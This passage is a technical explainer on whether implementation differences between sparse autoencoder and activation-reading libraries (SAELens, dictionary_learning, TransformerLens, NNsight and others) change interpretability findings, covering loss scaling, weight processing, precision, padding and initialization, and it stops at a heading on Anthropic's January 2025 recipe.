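# Do implementation differences between interpretability libraries change scientific conclusions?

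## Sparse autoencoders, the libraries that train them, and what counts as a changed conclusion

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts, called features, that a person can inspect. SAEs are the main method of dictionary learning, a part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a trained network computes. Several groups have written libraries for training SAEs, and a paper that reports a model's features typically relies on one of them. Somebody who repeats the work with another library will almost certainly get different numbers, which may or may not affect the finding.

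### Why researchers decompose activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token (a word or a piece of one) as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), reverse-engineering a network usually involves decomposition, description and validation, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are used for decomposition, which splits the network into parts. Neurons, the single entries of such a vector, make poor units for this, even though they are the obvious choice. For example, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

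A likely cause is superposition. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature is a direction in activation space (a particular mixture of neurons) and only a few features are present at a time. Under this hypothesis, finding the features means finding more directions than there are neurons. But an activation vector can then be written as a sum of directions in infinitely many ways, and only the requirement that the sum use few directions narrows them down.

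Older dictionary-learning algorithms can also search for such sums. Bricken and colleagues preferred SAEs because they scale to very large datasets, and because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model cannot access. They trained on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

### The equations

Let $x$ be an activation vector of length $d$, and let the SAE have $m$ features, with $m$ usually much larger than $d$. The encoder computes how active each feature is:

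$$f(x) = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

The decoder rebuilds the input from those activations:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the two weight matrices and the two bias vectors to make a loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

A feature consists of one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which detects it, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ form the dictionary. The squared term in the loss measures reconstruction error. The sum is the L1 penalty, which increases the loss as features become more active, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

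The original SAEs used ReLU as the activation function $\sigma$, which sets negative values to zero. Their L1 penalty lowers the activations of useful features along with useless ones, an effect that Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) call shrinkage in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*. TopK SAEs avoid the penalty by keeping only the $k$ largest activations for each token, and BatchTopK SAEs keep an average of $k$ per token across a batch. JumpReLU SAEs set a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for each feature, and they replace L1 with a different sparsity term.

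Even the standard formulas vary. Bricken and colleagues subtract $b_{\text{dec}}$ from the input to the ReLU encoder, whereas Shu and colleagues do not. Both versions can express the same functions, since $W_{\text{enc}} b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant that $b_{\text{enc}}$ can absorb, but they train differently because $b_{\text{dec}}$ receives a different gradient. Many differences between libraries likewise affect training without changing which functions the autoencoder can express.

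L0 is the average number of features active on one token. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows a case in which an SAE learns the correct features only at the correct L0, so a comparison of two SAEs with different L0 can't separate the effect of the code from the effect of sparsity. A dead feature is one that never, or almost never, becomes active. The number of dead features counted depends on how many tokens the code checks. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the initial weights.

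### The software

Researchers usually rely on two pieces of software to find the language model features they publish. One reads activations out of the model, and the other trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on them.

TransformerLens is the older of the two libraries commonly used to read activations. According to the project, Neel Nanda wrote it after leaving the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, and Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson maintain it. For years its distinguishing feature was that it rebuilt every supported model in its own code, so that one script would run on all of them. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, noted that each new architecture needs manual work and that the rebuilt model can differ numerically from the original. In April, Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, announced a new loader that wraps the original model code from Hugging Face, the company whose Transformers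 library is the standard source for open models. Dumas's description now fits only the old loader, which still works. Earlier studies that used the old loader still depend on the rebuilt models.

NNsight, from the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) team at Northeastern University, has always wrapped the model's original code. A researcher writes ordinary Python that reads or edits internal values, and the library runs those lines between the model's own computations. *NNsight and NDIF*, by Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, also introduces a shared service that runs such experiments remotely on models as large as Llama 3.1 405B.

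SAELens has the widest range of the libraries that train SAEs. SAELens' *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* lists Joseph Bloom and David Chanin as the library's maintainers. SAELens has a separate configuration class for each SAE type and lets users choose between Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's sparsity losses for JumpReLU. It gets activations from TransformerLens by default.

The dictionary_learning library takes its activations from NNsight. In *Dictionary learning via sparse autoencoders on neural network activations*, Marks, Karvonen and Mueller give each published method its own trainer. Their modified optimizer can hold every decoder vector at length 1 throughout training. The code is meant to be quick for researchers to change, and Karvonen estimates that a new SAE type fits in one file of about 350 lines.

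EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains sparsify, formerly called sae. The library trains TopK SAEs, and EleutherAI does not plan to add the L1 penalty. According to EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, the library computes activations during training instead of storing them on disk so that storage doesn't limit the size of the model, but each new trial of a setting requires running the model again.

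The OpenMOSS team's Language-Model-SAEs, since renamed *Llamascopium*, spreads training over many processors to reach millions of features. OpenMOSS credits SAELens with inspiring the library's configuration and some training details, and the library relies heavily on TransformerLens. If Llamascopium and SAELens agree on a result, that may be because of their shared origins. Agreement between SAELens and dictionary_learning is better evidence for a result.

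TopK is the only established SAE type that all four libraries can train, so a comparison across all of them has to use it. SAELens now labels TopK a legacy architecture and recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU, and many current users have stopped using TopK.

Outsiders know the laboratories' private code only through descriptions. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2025) listed the equations, starting values and default settings of the team's training setup, but did not include the code. An early version of the page gave the range for the initial decoder weights as $\pm 1/n$, where $n$ is the length of the activation vector. The corrected version gives $\pm 1/\sqrt{n}$. Anyone who coded from the early version for Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with $n = 2304$, started with decoder weights 48 times too small.

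The corrected page is still ambiguous enough that two careful readers could implement it differently. It defines $t$ as the logarithm of the JumpReLU threshold and initializes $t$ to 0.1, which, taken literally, makes the initial threshold about 1.11. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* offers settings for matching Anthropic's setup that initialize the threshold itself to 0.1. Anthropic also sets the encoder biases from data so that each feature starts with a chosen firing rate, which may offset much of this difference.

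### Four levels of difference

Two libraries that train an SAE by the same method on the same layer can produce different weights. The resulting SAEs can also differ in their scores, such as reconstruction error, L0 or loss recovered (the share of the model's predictive performance that remains when reconstructions replace the original activations), and in their features, with some directions appearing in only one dictionary. A researcher could also draw different conclusions from them, for instance about whether a model has a feature for flattery or whether one SAE type beats another.

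A difference in weights between two SAEs can affect their scores, their features and the claim based on them, but often it doesn't affect all three. For example, swapping feature 12 with feature 4,000 changes the weight file but nothing else about the SAE. Two SAEs can also have equal L0 and equal reconstruction error while many of their features have no counterpart in the other, even when only the seed differs.

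Whether a change in the features changes the conclusion depends on the kind of claim. Bricken and colleagues argued that the typical feature in their dictionaries is interpretable. That claim covers thousands of features, so it could hold even if a large share of them were replaced. A claim that one particular feature exists, or that it drives a certain behavior, is more vulnerable because it can't be tested with a second library that does not find the feature.

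A claim can also change even if the weights stay the same. If a paper ranks two SAE types by loss recovered, a second evaluation program that uses a different baseline for that metric may reverse the ranking without any retraining. A match or mismatch at one level is therefore weak evidence about the others, and each level needs its own check.

### Rescaling every decoder vector

Anthropic's January 2025 setup contains an example of a difference confined to the weights. Anthropic lets decoder vectors take any length during training. With a plain L1 penalty, the SAE could then halve a feature's penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving the feature's activation and doubling the length of its decoder vector. One fix is to hold the vectors at length 1, as dictionary_learning can. Anthropic instead multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder vector in the sparsity term,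 so this rescaling no longer lowers the penalty.

To simplify later analysis, the team then converts the finished SAE into one whose decoder vectors all have length 1. Take feature $i$, with encoder row $w_i$, encoder bias $b_i$, threshold $\theta_i$ and decoder vector $d_i$, and write $c_i$ for the length of $d_i$. The conversion is:

$$w_i' = c_i w_i, \qquad b_i' = c_i b_i, \qquad \theta_i' = c_i \theta_i, \qquad d_i' = d_i / c_i$$

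The decoder bias is unchanged. The input to the activation function and the threshold are both $c_i$ times larger, so the feature is active on the same tokens as before. Its activation is $c_i$ times larger and its decoder vector is $c_i$ times shorter, so their product $f_i d_i$, the feature's entire contribution to the reconstruction, stays the same.

Every encoder row and decoder vector whose length was not already 1 has changed, often by a lot. Reconstruction error, L0 and loss recovered are the same, apart from rounding. The features are also unchanged, because researchers match features between dictionaries by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. Comparing the two files number by number would therefore show a large discrepancy, even though the SAEs make identical predictions.

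Rescaling gives an equivalent SAE only if the threshold is rescaled too, and Anthropic's published formulas cover the weights and biases but omit the threshold. Suppose a decoder vector has length 2, the threshold is 0.1, and the encoder produces 0.08 on some token, so the feature is inactive. If the encoder is rescaled but the threshold is not, the value becomes 0.16 and the feature switches on. For decoder vectors shorter than 1, the same mistake can turn off features that should be active. Omitting this one line of code therefore changes the SAE's L0 and its reconstructions.

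Some quantities change even when the conversion is correct. The plain sum of activations, which some libraries report as an L1 score, depends on the units. So does the result of any experiment that sets a feature to a fixed value, such as 10, and observes the model's behavior. Before the conversion, a value of 10 adds a vector of length $10c_i$ along the feature's direction. After it, the same value adds a vector of length 10. Two papers could disagree about how strongly a feature steers a model only because they use different units.

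### The question, stated exactly

With the method, the model and the data held fixed, does changing the code change the claim by more than changing the seed does?

Seed variation is a natural baseline for comparing libraries, because a scientific finding should not depend on the seed. Let $q(A, s)$ be the quantity a claim rests on when library $A$ trains an SAE with seed $s$. Suppose a researcher trains several SAEs with each of two libraries, $A$ and $B$. The choice of library matters to the claim if the two averages of $q$ differ by more than two runs of the same library typically do. For a yes-or-no claim, it matters if two runs from different libraries disagree more often than two runs from the same library with different seeds. A gap smaller than the seed variation may still be real, and enough runs would detect it, but ignoring it is no riskier than publishing a result from a single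 SAE. If changing the seed overturns the claim about as often as changing the library does, the claim itself is unreliable, whichever library is used.

One run from each library is not enough to answer the question, because the difference between the runs mixes the effect of the library with the effect of the random seed. Using the same seed in both does not help, because each program draws its random numbers in its own order. Seed 42 in SAELens and seed 42 in Llamascopium produce unrelated starting weights. Llamascopium also takes a separate seed for shuffling its data, according to the OpenMOSS documentation.

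Holding the method fixed is hard when comparing libraries. A method is what its published description specifies, and the implementation includes whatever the description leaves open. SAELens offers an SAE type based on matching pursuit, an algorithm that picks features one at a time, and lists its departures from the original paper: an added decoder bias and a cap on the number of steps. Anyone who compares this version with the original code is comparing two methods unless they switch off the bias and raise the cap. Most papers don't specify a number format, so that choice is part of the implementation. SAELens' maintainers report that SAEs often train badly in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, and they are not sure why.

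Cost is a weak reason not to train SAEs with multiple random seeds, at least on small models. According to Karvonen, training six SAEs with about 16,000 features each on Gemma 2 2B, for 200 million tokens, takes roughly six hours on one consumer graphics card and costs $1.20.

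## Checking that both libraries read the same activations

If one library reads activations through TransformerLens and another through NNsight, their SAEs may train on different values. If they do, a difference between the SAEs' dictionaries can't be attributed to the SAE code. Anyone comparing libraries should first run the same tokens through both TransformerLens and NNsight and compare the activation vectors. Comparing the model's predictions is not enough, because some of the differences below change the activations without changing the predictions.

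The two libraries tend to fail in different ways. TransformerLens' old loader rebuilds each model, so a mistake in its code produces wrong values. The project's tests execute 66% of the 827 statements in the loader's main file (TransformerLens, *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, 2026). NNsight runs Hugging Face's own code, so it gets the arithmetic right, but the researcher still has to pick the right object from that code, and any new release can rename or repackage that object.

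TransformerLens' new loader also wraps the original code, but it needs an adapter for each architecture, and adapters have bugs too. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* lists the usual causes of divergence. The most common is wrong settings for rotary position encoding, which represents how far apart two tokens are, followed by a wrong number of key-value heads in the attention layers, and then a missing rescaling of the input embeddings in Gemma and T5. All three change the model's output as well as its activations, so they show up in the logits, the model's raw scores for each possible next token.

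### Weight processing

Each layer of a transformer reads from a running vector, the residual stream, and adds its results to it. By default, TransformerLens' old loader rewrites the model's weights to make them easier to analyze, and one of its changes alters the residual stream.

The best-known rewrite is layer-norm folding. Before each attention or MLP (feed-forward) block, layer norm shifts and rescales the vector to mean 0 and variance 1. Call the result $z$, written as a row. The model then multiplies $z$ entry by entry by learned numbers $w$, adds learned numbers $b$, and passes the result to a linear layer with weights $W$ and bias $B$. As *further comments*, a note on the TransformerLens code, explains, the linear layer can absorb $w$ and $b$:

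$$\big(z\,\mathrm{diag}(w) + b\big)W + B = z\,W_{\text{eff}} + B_{\text{eff}}, \qquad W_{\text{eff}} = \mathrm{diag}(w)\,W, \qquad B_{\text{eff}} = bW + B$$

The linear layer's output is the same either way, but anyone who reads the layer norm's output now gets $z$ instead of $z\,\mathrm{diag}(w) + b$.

TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* describes three other default rewrites. In exact arithmetic, the four have these effects on a model with standard layer norm:

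| Rewrite | Activations that change | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Fold layer norm | Layer-norm outputs | Same |
| Center the weights that write to the residual stream | Residual stream, attention outputs, MLP outputs | Same |
| Center the unembedding (the final map to logits) | None before the logits | Logits shift by a constant at each position; probabilities stay the same |
| Fold value biases | Attention values and head outputs | Same |

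None of the four alters the activations of the neurons inside an MLP, so SAEs trained there, such as those of Bricken and colleagues, are unaffected. Centering is the main concern for an SAE trained on the residual stream, because it subtracts the mean of each vector's entries, so that (3, 1, 2) becomes (1, −1, 0). The model's predictions stay the same because the next layer norm would have subtracted that mean anyway. Llama and Gemma use RMSNorm, a variant that doesn't subtract the mean, so centering would alter their predictions.

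Suppose someone trains an SAE on raw activations and later applies it to centered ones. If $m$ is the mean of the entries of $x$, and $w_i$ is feature $i$'s encoder row, the feature's input changes to

$$w_i \cdot (x - m\mathbf{1}) = w_i \cdot x - m \sum_j w_{ij}$$

Features whose encoder weights sum to zero are unaffected, but others can switch on or off, and more will when $m$ is large. Retraining on centered activations is probably less harmful, because centering removes only one direction out of hundreds or thousands.

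The default now depends on the loader. TransformerLens's new loader keeps the raw weights unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`, which applies all four rewrites. Loading GPT-2 with the old and new loaders on default settings therefore produces different residual streams. Both are valid, and the maintainers recommend processed weights for tracing a prediction back to individual components and raw weights for matching Hugging Face. But a paper that names only the model and the layer doesn't specify which activations it used.

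### Precision, attention code and hardware

Rounding usually changes the activations and the output slightly. The TransformerLens maintainers have measured the differences to expect between the new loader and Hugging Face. In 32-bit arithmetic with "eager" attention, the plain implementation, the largest difference is typically below 0.00005, and they treat 0.0001 or more as suspicious. PyTorch's fused attention code, known as SDPA, sums numbers in a different order, which raises the expected limit to 0.0005. In bfloat16 the limit is 0.01, so a bug that shifts values by 0.005 would look like rounding error there but exceed the limits for 32-bit arithmetic.

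An easy way to tell a rounding difference from a bug is to run both versions in 64-bit arithmetic. According to TransformerLens, a rounding difference then shrinks by about eight orders of magnitude, whereas a difference caused by a bug stays the same size. Its maintainers then compare the two versions layer by layer, starting with a single token, and look for the bug where the values first diverge.

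These limits are absolute, so they need adjusting for the size of the activations. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports average growth of about 4.5% per layer in GPT2-XL, or roughly eightfold over the model's 48 layers. Large values also round more coarsely. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers, so 300.7 becomes 300.

How a model is converted to bfloat16 can change its activations. *Logit Divergence Between Models Differently Converted to torch.bfloat16* (2025) compares two copies of a model converted in different ways, and the gap between their layer outputs widens over 30 layers. Batch size can also change a model's outputs. In *Why do the value of logits change...*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user found that the logits of Llama 3 8B Instruct for one prompt changed when the batch held two or three copies of that prompt.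 The difference disappeared in 32-bit precision.

Small numerical errors matter most where a model selects some components and leaves out the rest. Mixtral sends each token to a few of its "expert" subnetworks, and rounding can change which ones. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that in half precision, the absolute error in Mixtral's logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002. It recommends skipping weight processing or using higher precision, since mathematically equivalent rewrites still round differently. Similarly, when the features ranked k and k+1 in a TopK SAE are nearly tied, rounding determines which one is active.

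Switching between fused and eager attention code changes the output only by rounding, but fused code doesn't expose the attention probabilities (how much weight each token gives to each earlier one). Studying those requires eager attention.

Some hardware differences are larger and easier to notice. mistovek016, a TransformerLens user, reported that a Qwen model produced mostly Chinese gibberish on a MacBook's graphics back end and normal text on a cloud GPU. The user was running the model in 16-bit precision, but a failure that large is more likely a bug than ordinary rounding.

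### The first token and padding

Many models are meant to receive a special beginning-of-text token, but not all libraries add it. TransformerLens' old loader adds one by default, whereas Hugging Face's GPT-2 tokenizer does not. The extra token changes the model's activations and output.

An extra token at the start of a text matters disproportionately for SAEs because, in many language models, the residual-stream vector at the first position is many times longer than at any other. Suppose it is 30 times longer in a text of 128 tokens. Its squared length is then 900 times that of an ordinary token, or 88% of the text's total. Reconstruction error is also squared, so much of the SAE's early training could go toward reconstructing a single, nearly constant vector. A library that rescales activations by their root-mean-square length would also shrink the ordinary tokens to about a third of their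 intended size. The effect is smaller in longer texts, which is one reason context length also matters in evaluation.

Leaving out the first position fixes most of this. But if the library did not add a special token, that position holds a real word, and the SAE never trains on it.

Padding is added to short prompts so that all prompts in a batch have the same length. Apart from rounding, it should not change the output or the activations at real tokens, but it does if the model attends to the padding or counts it when numbering positions. The padding also has activations, which the SAE code must discard. Libraries that pack documents into full-length sequences avoid these problems, but experiments on short prompts often can't do this.

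TransformerLens has had trouble with both special tokens and padding. Ecosyste.ms, an index of public issue trackers, lists a proposal to turn off the beginning-of-text token for Bloom and a bug report that the padding side was inconsistent with Hugging Face's. In *Batch vs single prompt outputs differ when using ReplacementModel*, louislichen reports that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave different results depending on whether prompts ran together or one at a time. A proposed TransformerLens patch fixed this for left padding, but the problem came back when the user ran a tool that replaces parts of the model with sparse, SAE-like components. Running one short prompt alone and then in a padded batch, both in 32-bit precision, is enough to detect the problem.

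### The silent change in Transformers 4.54

Before version 4.54 of Hugging Face's Transformers library, released in July 2025, a Llama or Qwen layer returned a tuple, a Python container whose first item was the tensor (array) of hidden states, meaning the residual stream after that layer. Dumas reports that from 4.54 on, these layers returned the tensor itself. The model's predictions and activations stayed the same, but a standard line of research code now selected the wrong part of the activations.

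That line is `output[0]`. Suppose a batch holds $B$ texts of $T$ tokens each, and each activation vector has length $d$. Under the old format, `output[0]` returns the first item of the tuple, which is the full $B \times T \times d$ tensor. Under the new format, `output` is the tensor itself, so `output[0]` returns only the first text's activations, a $T \times d$ tensor. Both are valid Python, so there is no error message.

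SAE training code often hides this mistake by flattening the result into a list of vectors of length $d$, which works with either shape. With 32 texts of 128 tokens, the code should collect 4,096 vectors per batch, but it would collect only 128 and discard the other 31 texts. Code that runs for a fixed number of batches would train the SAE on about 3% of the intended data. Code that runs until it has a fixed number of vectors would run the model 32 times as often, and the only symptom might be a slow job. The SAE's loss could look normal in either case, because the vectors are real activations.

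The same problem affects interventions. A line that adds a steering vector to `output[0]` used to affect every prompt in the batch and now affects only the first. If the researcher averages over 32 prompts, the measured effect is about 1/32 of its true size. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that a feature that steers the model strongly does almost nothing, even though the SAE code is not at fault.

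A test on one prompt would miss the bug, because with $B = 1$ the two versions contain the same numbers and differ only in a missing axis. Code that selects the last token with `output[0][:, -1, :]` does raise an error, because it requires three axes and only two remain. The reverse mismatch also crashes. Santosh Bhavani (2026), in *fix(examples): te_llama compatibility with transformers >= 4.57*, repaired an NVIDIA example whose custom Llama layer still returned a tuple to a model that now expected a tensor. He attributes the break to transformers 4.57, the version he tested.

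Users had little warning of the new return format. Hugging Face's release notes, *pypi transformers 4.54.0*, do not include it among the six breaking changes they list, though the "Refactors" section mentions moving the handling of hidden states and attention outputs out of the model code. Hugging Face's *model output tracing* explains that hooks attached from outside now collect these values. Layers therefore no longer need to return them in a tuple, which probably explains the change.

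According to Dumas, the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, but he does not name any, so the number of affected published results is unknown. The change did not affect TransformerLens' old loader, because it never runs Hugging Face's layer code. Researchers cannot simply delete every `[0]`, because in NNsight 0.8.4 (November 2026) a GPT-2 block outputs a plain tensor while the attention module inside it still returns a tuple.

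### What nnterp checks when it loads a model

Dumas' nnterp is a thin wrapper around NNsight that gives corresponding parts of different models the same names. Its `layers_output[i]` returns the hidden-state tensor whether or not the model's layer returns it inside a tuple. It also runs tests whenever someone loads a model, and those tests caught the 4.54 change on the day of its release.

The tests check that every layer's output has the shape batch × tokens × vector length. A selection that has lost its batch axis fails this check. If the user turned on access to attention probabilities, the tests check that each token's probabilities sum to 1 and that editing them changes the model's output. They also check that other interventions take effect and that skipping layers preserves causality. nnterp warns users if it has not been tested with their version of NNsight or Transformers, and they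 can then run the full test suite themselves.

Dumas calls these tests sanity checks and does not claim they prove correctness. According to nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing*, they can miss, for example, a model that transforms its attention probabilities after the point where nnterp reads them. The tests also don't protect code that bypasses nnterp's accessors. NNsight's cache, for instance, still returns raw tuples, and Dumas lists a helper for it as future work.

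Most of the mismatches described earlier would also pass. Activations have the right shape even if they are centered, in bfloat16, or from a text without its beginning-of-text token. A model with the wrong position encoding still produces attention probabilities that sum to 1 and still responds to interventions. To catch these mismatches, a researcher has to compare the values with those from a reference run on the same token IDs, using a batch of at least two texts of different lengths.

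## Comparing the training recipes line by line

Once two libraries read the same activations, the next place to look for differences is the SAE training code. A name such as "L1 SAE" or "JumpReLU SAE" specifies the activation function and the general form of the loss, but not the units of the loss, the scale of the data, the starting weights or how the program finds the largest activations. Many of these choices cause problems only when someone copies a setting from one library to another without converting it.

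### Loss scaling

The reconstruction error in an L1 SAE's loss can take several forms. Anthropic uses the plain squared error. So does the standard trainer in dictionary_learning, at least in the copy of its code released with *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik et al., 2025). Dividing the squared error by the variance of the data makes errors easier to compare across layers. SAELens offered a normalized error until version 6. A third form is the square root of the squared error, which is the length of the error vector.

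Suppose the activations grow tenfold, as they might in a later layer. An SAE with decoder vectors of length 1 then needs feature activations ten times as large to reconstruct them equally well, so the L1 penalty grows tenfold. The error grows by an amount that depends on its form:

| Error term | Error grows by | L1 penalty grows by | Penalty's relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error ÷ variance | 1 | 10 | Rises tenfold |
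| Squared error | 100 | 10 | Falls tenfold |
| Square root of squared error | 10 | 10 | Stays the same |

An example with a single feature makes the effect concrete. Let the input be $c$ times the feature's decoder vector. With plain squared error, the SAE minimizes $(c - f)^2 + \lambda f$, and the best activation is

$$f = c - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $c = 1$, the penalty shrinks the activation to 0.75, a loss of 25%. At $c = 10$ the activation is 9.75, a loss of 2.5%. If the code divides the error by a variance $V$, the best activation is $c - \lambda V/2$. At $c = 1$ and $V = 1$ this is again 0.75. But if the data are scaled up tenfold with the same $\lambda$, $c$ becomes 10 and $V$ becomes 100. The formula then gives $10 - 25 = -15$, so the ReLU sets the feature to zero.

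With the square root, the shrinkage depends on $r$, the length of the error that the feature can't remove. For $\lambda$ below 1, the best activation is $c - \lambda r/\sqrt{1 - \lambda^2}$, if that is positive. Both $c$ and $r$ grow tenfold, so the percentage lost stays the same.

If $V$ is a constant, the first two forms are the same method, because multiplying the normalized loss by $V$ gives the plain loss with coefficient $\lambda V$. Adjusting $\lambda$ until both SAEs have the same L0 removes the difference. The square root is a different method, and no choice of $\lambda$ makes it equivalent to the other two. When the root is taken for each token separately, a token with an error of length 10 gets ten times the weight of a token with an error of length 1, whereas squared error gives it a hundred times the weight.

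Normalizing by each batch's own variance makes the effective penalty vary from batch to batch, so it too is more than a change of units. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2025), the OpenAI paper that introduced TopK SAEs for language models, avoids this by computing the normalization constant once, at the start of training.

In the copy that Pach and colleagues released, the `l2_loss` values logged by the standard and JumpReLU trainers are not directly comparable. The standard trainer logs the average length of the error vector, while the JumpReLU trainer logs the squared error. An average error length of 5 would appear as 5 in the standard trainer's log and as 25 or more in the JumpReLU trainer's log.

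### Summing or averaging over dimensions

PyTorch's built-in squared-error function averages over all the entries of a vector by default. Anthropic's formula sums over them. For GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, the averaged loss is

$$\frac{1}{768}\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i = \frac{1}{768}\Big(\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + 768\,\lambda \sum_i f_i\Big)$$

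The factor outside the brackets does not affect which SAE minimizes the loss. The penalty coefficient inside the brackets is $768\lambda$, so a coefficient copied from code that sums the reconstruction error has 768 times as strong an effect in code that averages it.

Anthropic's April 2024 training update suggests $\lambda = 5$ for data scaled to an average length of $\sqrt{768} \approx 28$. In code that averages the squared error over the 768 dimensions instead of summing it, this acts like a coefficient of 3,840. When a feature with a decoder vector of length 1 first switches on, it reduces the summed squared error at a rate of at most $2 \times 28 = 56$ per unit of activation, far less than the penalty of 3,840 per unit. The loss for a typical token is therefore lowest when no features are active.

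A sparsity coefficient copied from another codebase can be wrong if one codebase sums the loss and the other averages it, so this is worth checking before copying. A small mismatch is more dangerous than one that makes the SAE unpublishable, because the SAE still trains and its L0 is only a little low.

### Normalizing the data

Anthropic multiplies the whole dataset by one constant so that the average length of an activation vector is $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of entries:

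$$x' = \frac{\sqrt{n}}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert_2}\,x$$

Scaling the activations is meant to make a given $\lambda$ mean the same thing for models of different sizes. SAELens offers this scaling through `normalize_activations="expected_average_only_in"` and recommends it for anyone matching Anthropic's setup.

The scaling removes the arbitrary units, but the same $\lambda$ can still give different sparsity on different activations. In Anthropic's results for small models, three SAEs were trained with $\lambda = 5$, 131,072 features and 200,000 steps. L0 was about 39 for the MLP layer of a one-layer model, 70 for an MLP layer of a four-layer model, and 33 for the four-layer model's residual stream.

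Gao and colleagues instead subtract the mean of each vector's entries, then scale each vector separately to length 1. This gives all tokens equal weight in the loss. The researchers think one of its main effects is to reduce the first token's outsized influence. However, the SAE no longer receives each vector's length, so no feature can represent it, and anyone who puts reconstructions back into the model has to restore the original lengths.

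If the training code divided the activations by a single constant $c$, the user can convert the trained SAE to work on the original activations by multiplying the encoder biases, decoder bias and thresholds by $c$ and leaving the weights unchanged. The `scale_biases` function in dictionary_learning does this. Feature activations also become $c$ times larger, so steering strengths and activation cutoffs chosen before the conversion need to be multiplied by $c$ too. This method doesn't work with per-token scaling because $c$ differs for every token.

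### Decoder vectors and the decoder bias

*Towards Monosemanticity* held decoder vectors at length 1. In April 2024, Anthropic let the lengths vary and adopted the length-weighted penalty. The team believed this was the most important change in its new setup but had not tested every change separately. The copy of dictionary_learning that Pach and colleagues released has a trainer for each version. SAELens version 6 dropped the fixed-length option for L1 SAEs, and its migration guide calls the newer penalty "always the right thing to do".

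The two versions take different paths during training. All these recipes use the Adam optimizer, which at first changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. A short decoder vector therefore turns through a larger angle than a long one. Anthropic suggests a starting length of about 0.1, and a vector of that length can turn about ten times as far in one step as a vector of length 1.

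TopK SAEs don't need either version because they have no sparsity penalty. Even so, Gao and colleagues found that resetting the vectors to length 1 after every training step slightly improved reconstruction in an SAE with about 131,000 features on GPT-2 small.

Libraries also differ in whether they subtract the decoder bias before encoding. Gao and colleagues subtract it, following Bricken and colleagues, but Anthropic's later recipes don't. In Pach and colleagues' released code, the BatchTopK SAE subtracts the bias and the JumpReLU SAE does not, so comparing the two SAE types within that library also compares two treatments of the bias. SAELens controls the subtraction with a setting, `apply_b_dec_to_input`.

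Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the reconstruction, and $\delta$ the gradient with respect to the encoder's values before the activation function. The decoder bias then receives these gradients:

$$\text{without subtraction: } g \qquad\qquad \text{with subtraction: } g - W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}\delta$$

When the bias is subtracted from the encoder's input, it centers that input as well as supplying the constant part of the reconstruction, so its starting value matters more. Gao and colleagues start it at the geometric median of a sample of activations, a kind of multidimensional midpoint, so the encoder receives roughly centered data from the first step. SAELens once let users choose the starting value, but since version 6 it has always used zero.

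If the data have a large mean $\mu$ and nothing removes it, the mean adds the same amount, $w_i \cdot \mu$, to the input of feature $i$ on every token. The feature starts out active on nearly every token if that amount is large and positive, and may never activate if it is large and negative. Training can correct this through the encoder bias, but a feature that never activates gets no gradient from the reconstruction error.

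### Starting weights

Current recipes usually initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so each feature starts out detecting the same direction it writes. The two directions can diverge during training. Without this step, a randomly initialized feature would detect one direction and add an unrelated one to the reconstruction, so activating it would usually increase the error.

Initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder has a large measured effect. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead features without precautions. Their two main remedies were this initialization and an auxiliary loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the others missed. With both, only 7% of features were dead in an SAE with 16 million features trained on GPT-4 activations. In a separate test on GPT-2 small, the transposed initialization also substantially reduced reconstruction error,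 but their special scaling of the encoder's length made no difference once its directions matched the decoder's. Two libraries that differ on the transpose will therefore produce dictionaries with very different numbers of live features, which could easily change a claim about how many features a model has.

The kind of layer matters too. The OpenMOSS team found that attention outputs occupy relatively few dimensions, and its *Language Model SAEs* identifies this as the key cause of dead features there. The team's remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, initializes the SAE differently on such data. A library without it may train good SAEs on the residual stream but poor ones on attention outputs.

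Some libraries also restart dead features during training, and this code can fail without raising an error. In the version that Pach and colleagues released, one trainer, which gradually changes the shape of the sparsity penalty, assigns new encoder weights with a line of the form `weight[deads][:n] = new`. Python first evaluates `weight[deads]`, which makes a copy, and the assignment changes only that copy. The program prints that it is resampling neurons, but their weights stay the same. The standard trainer in the same folder assigns the weights correctly. Both trainers leave restarts off by default, so the bug affects only people who turned them on.

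### Anthropic's January 2025 recipe

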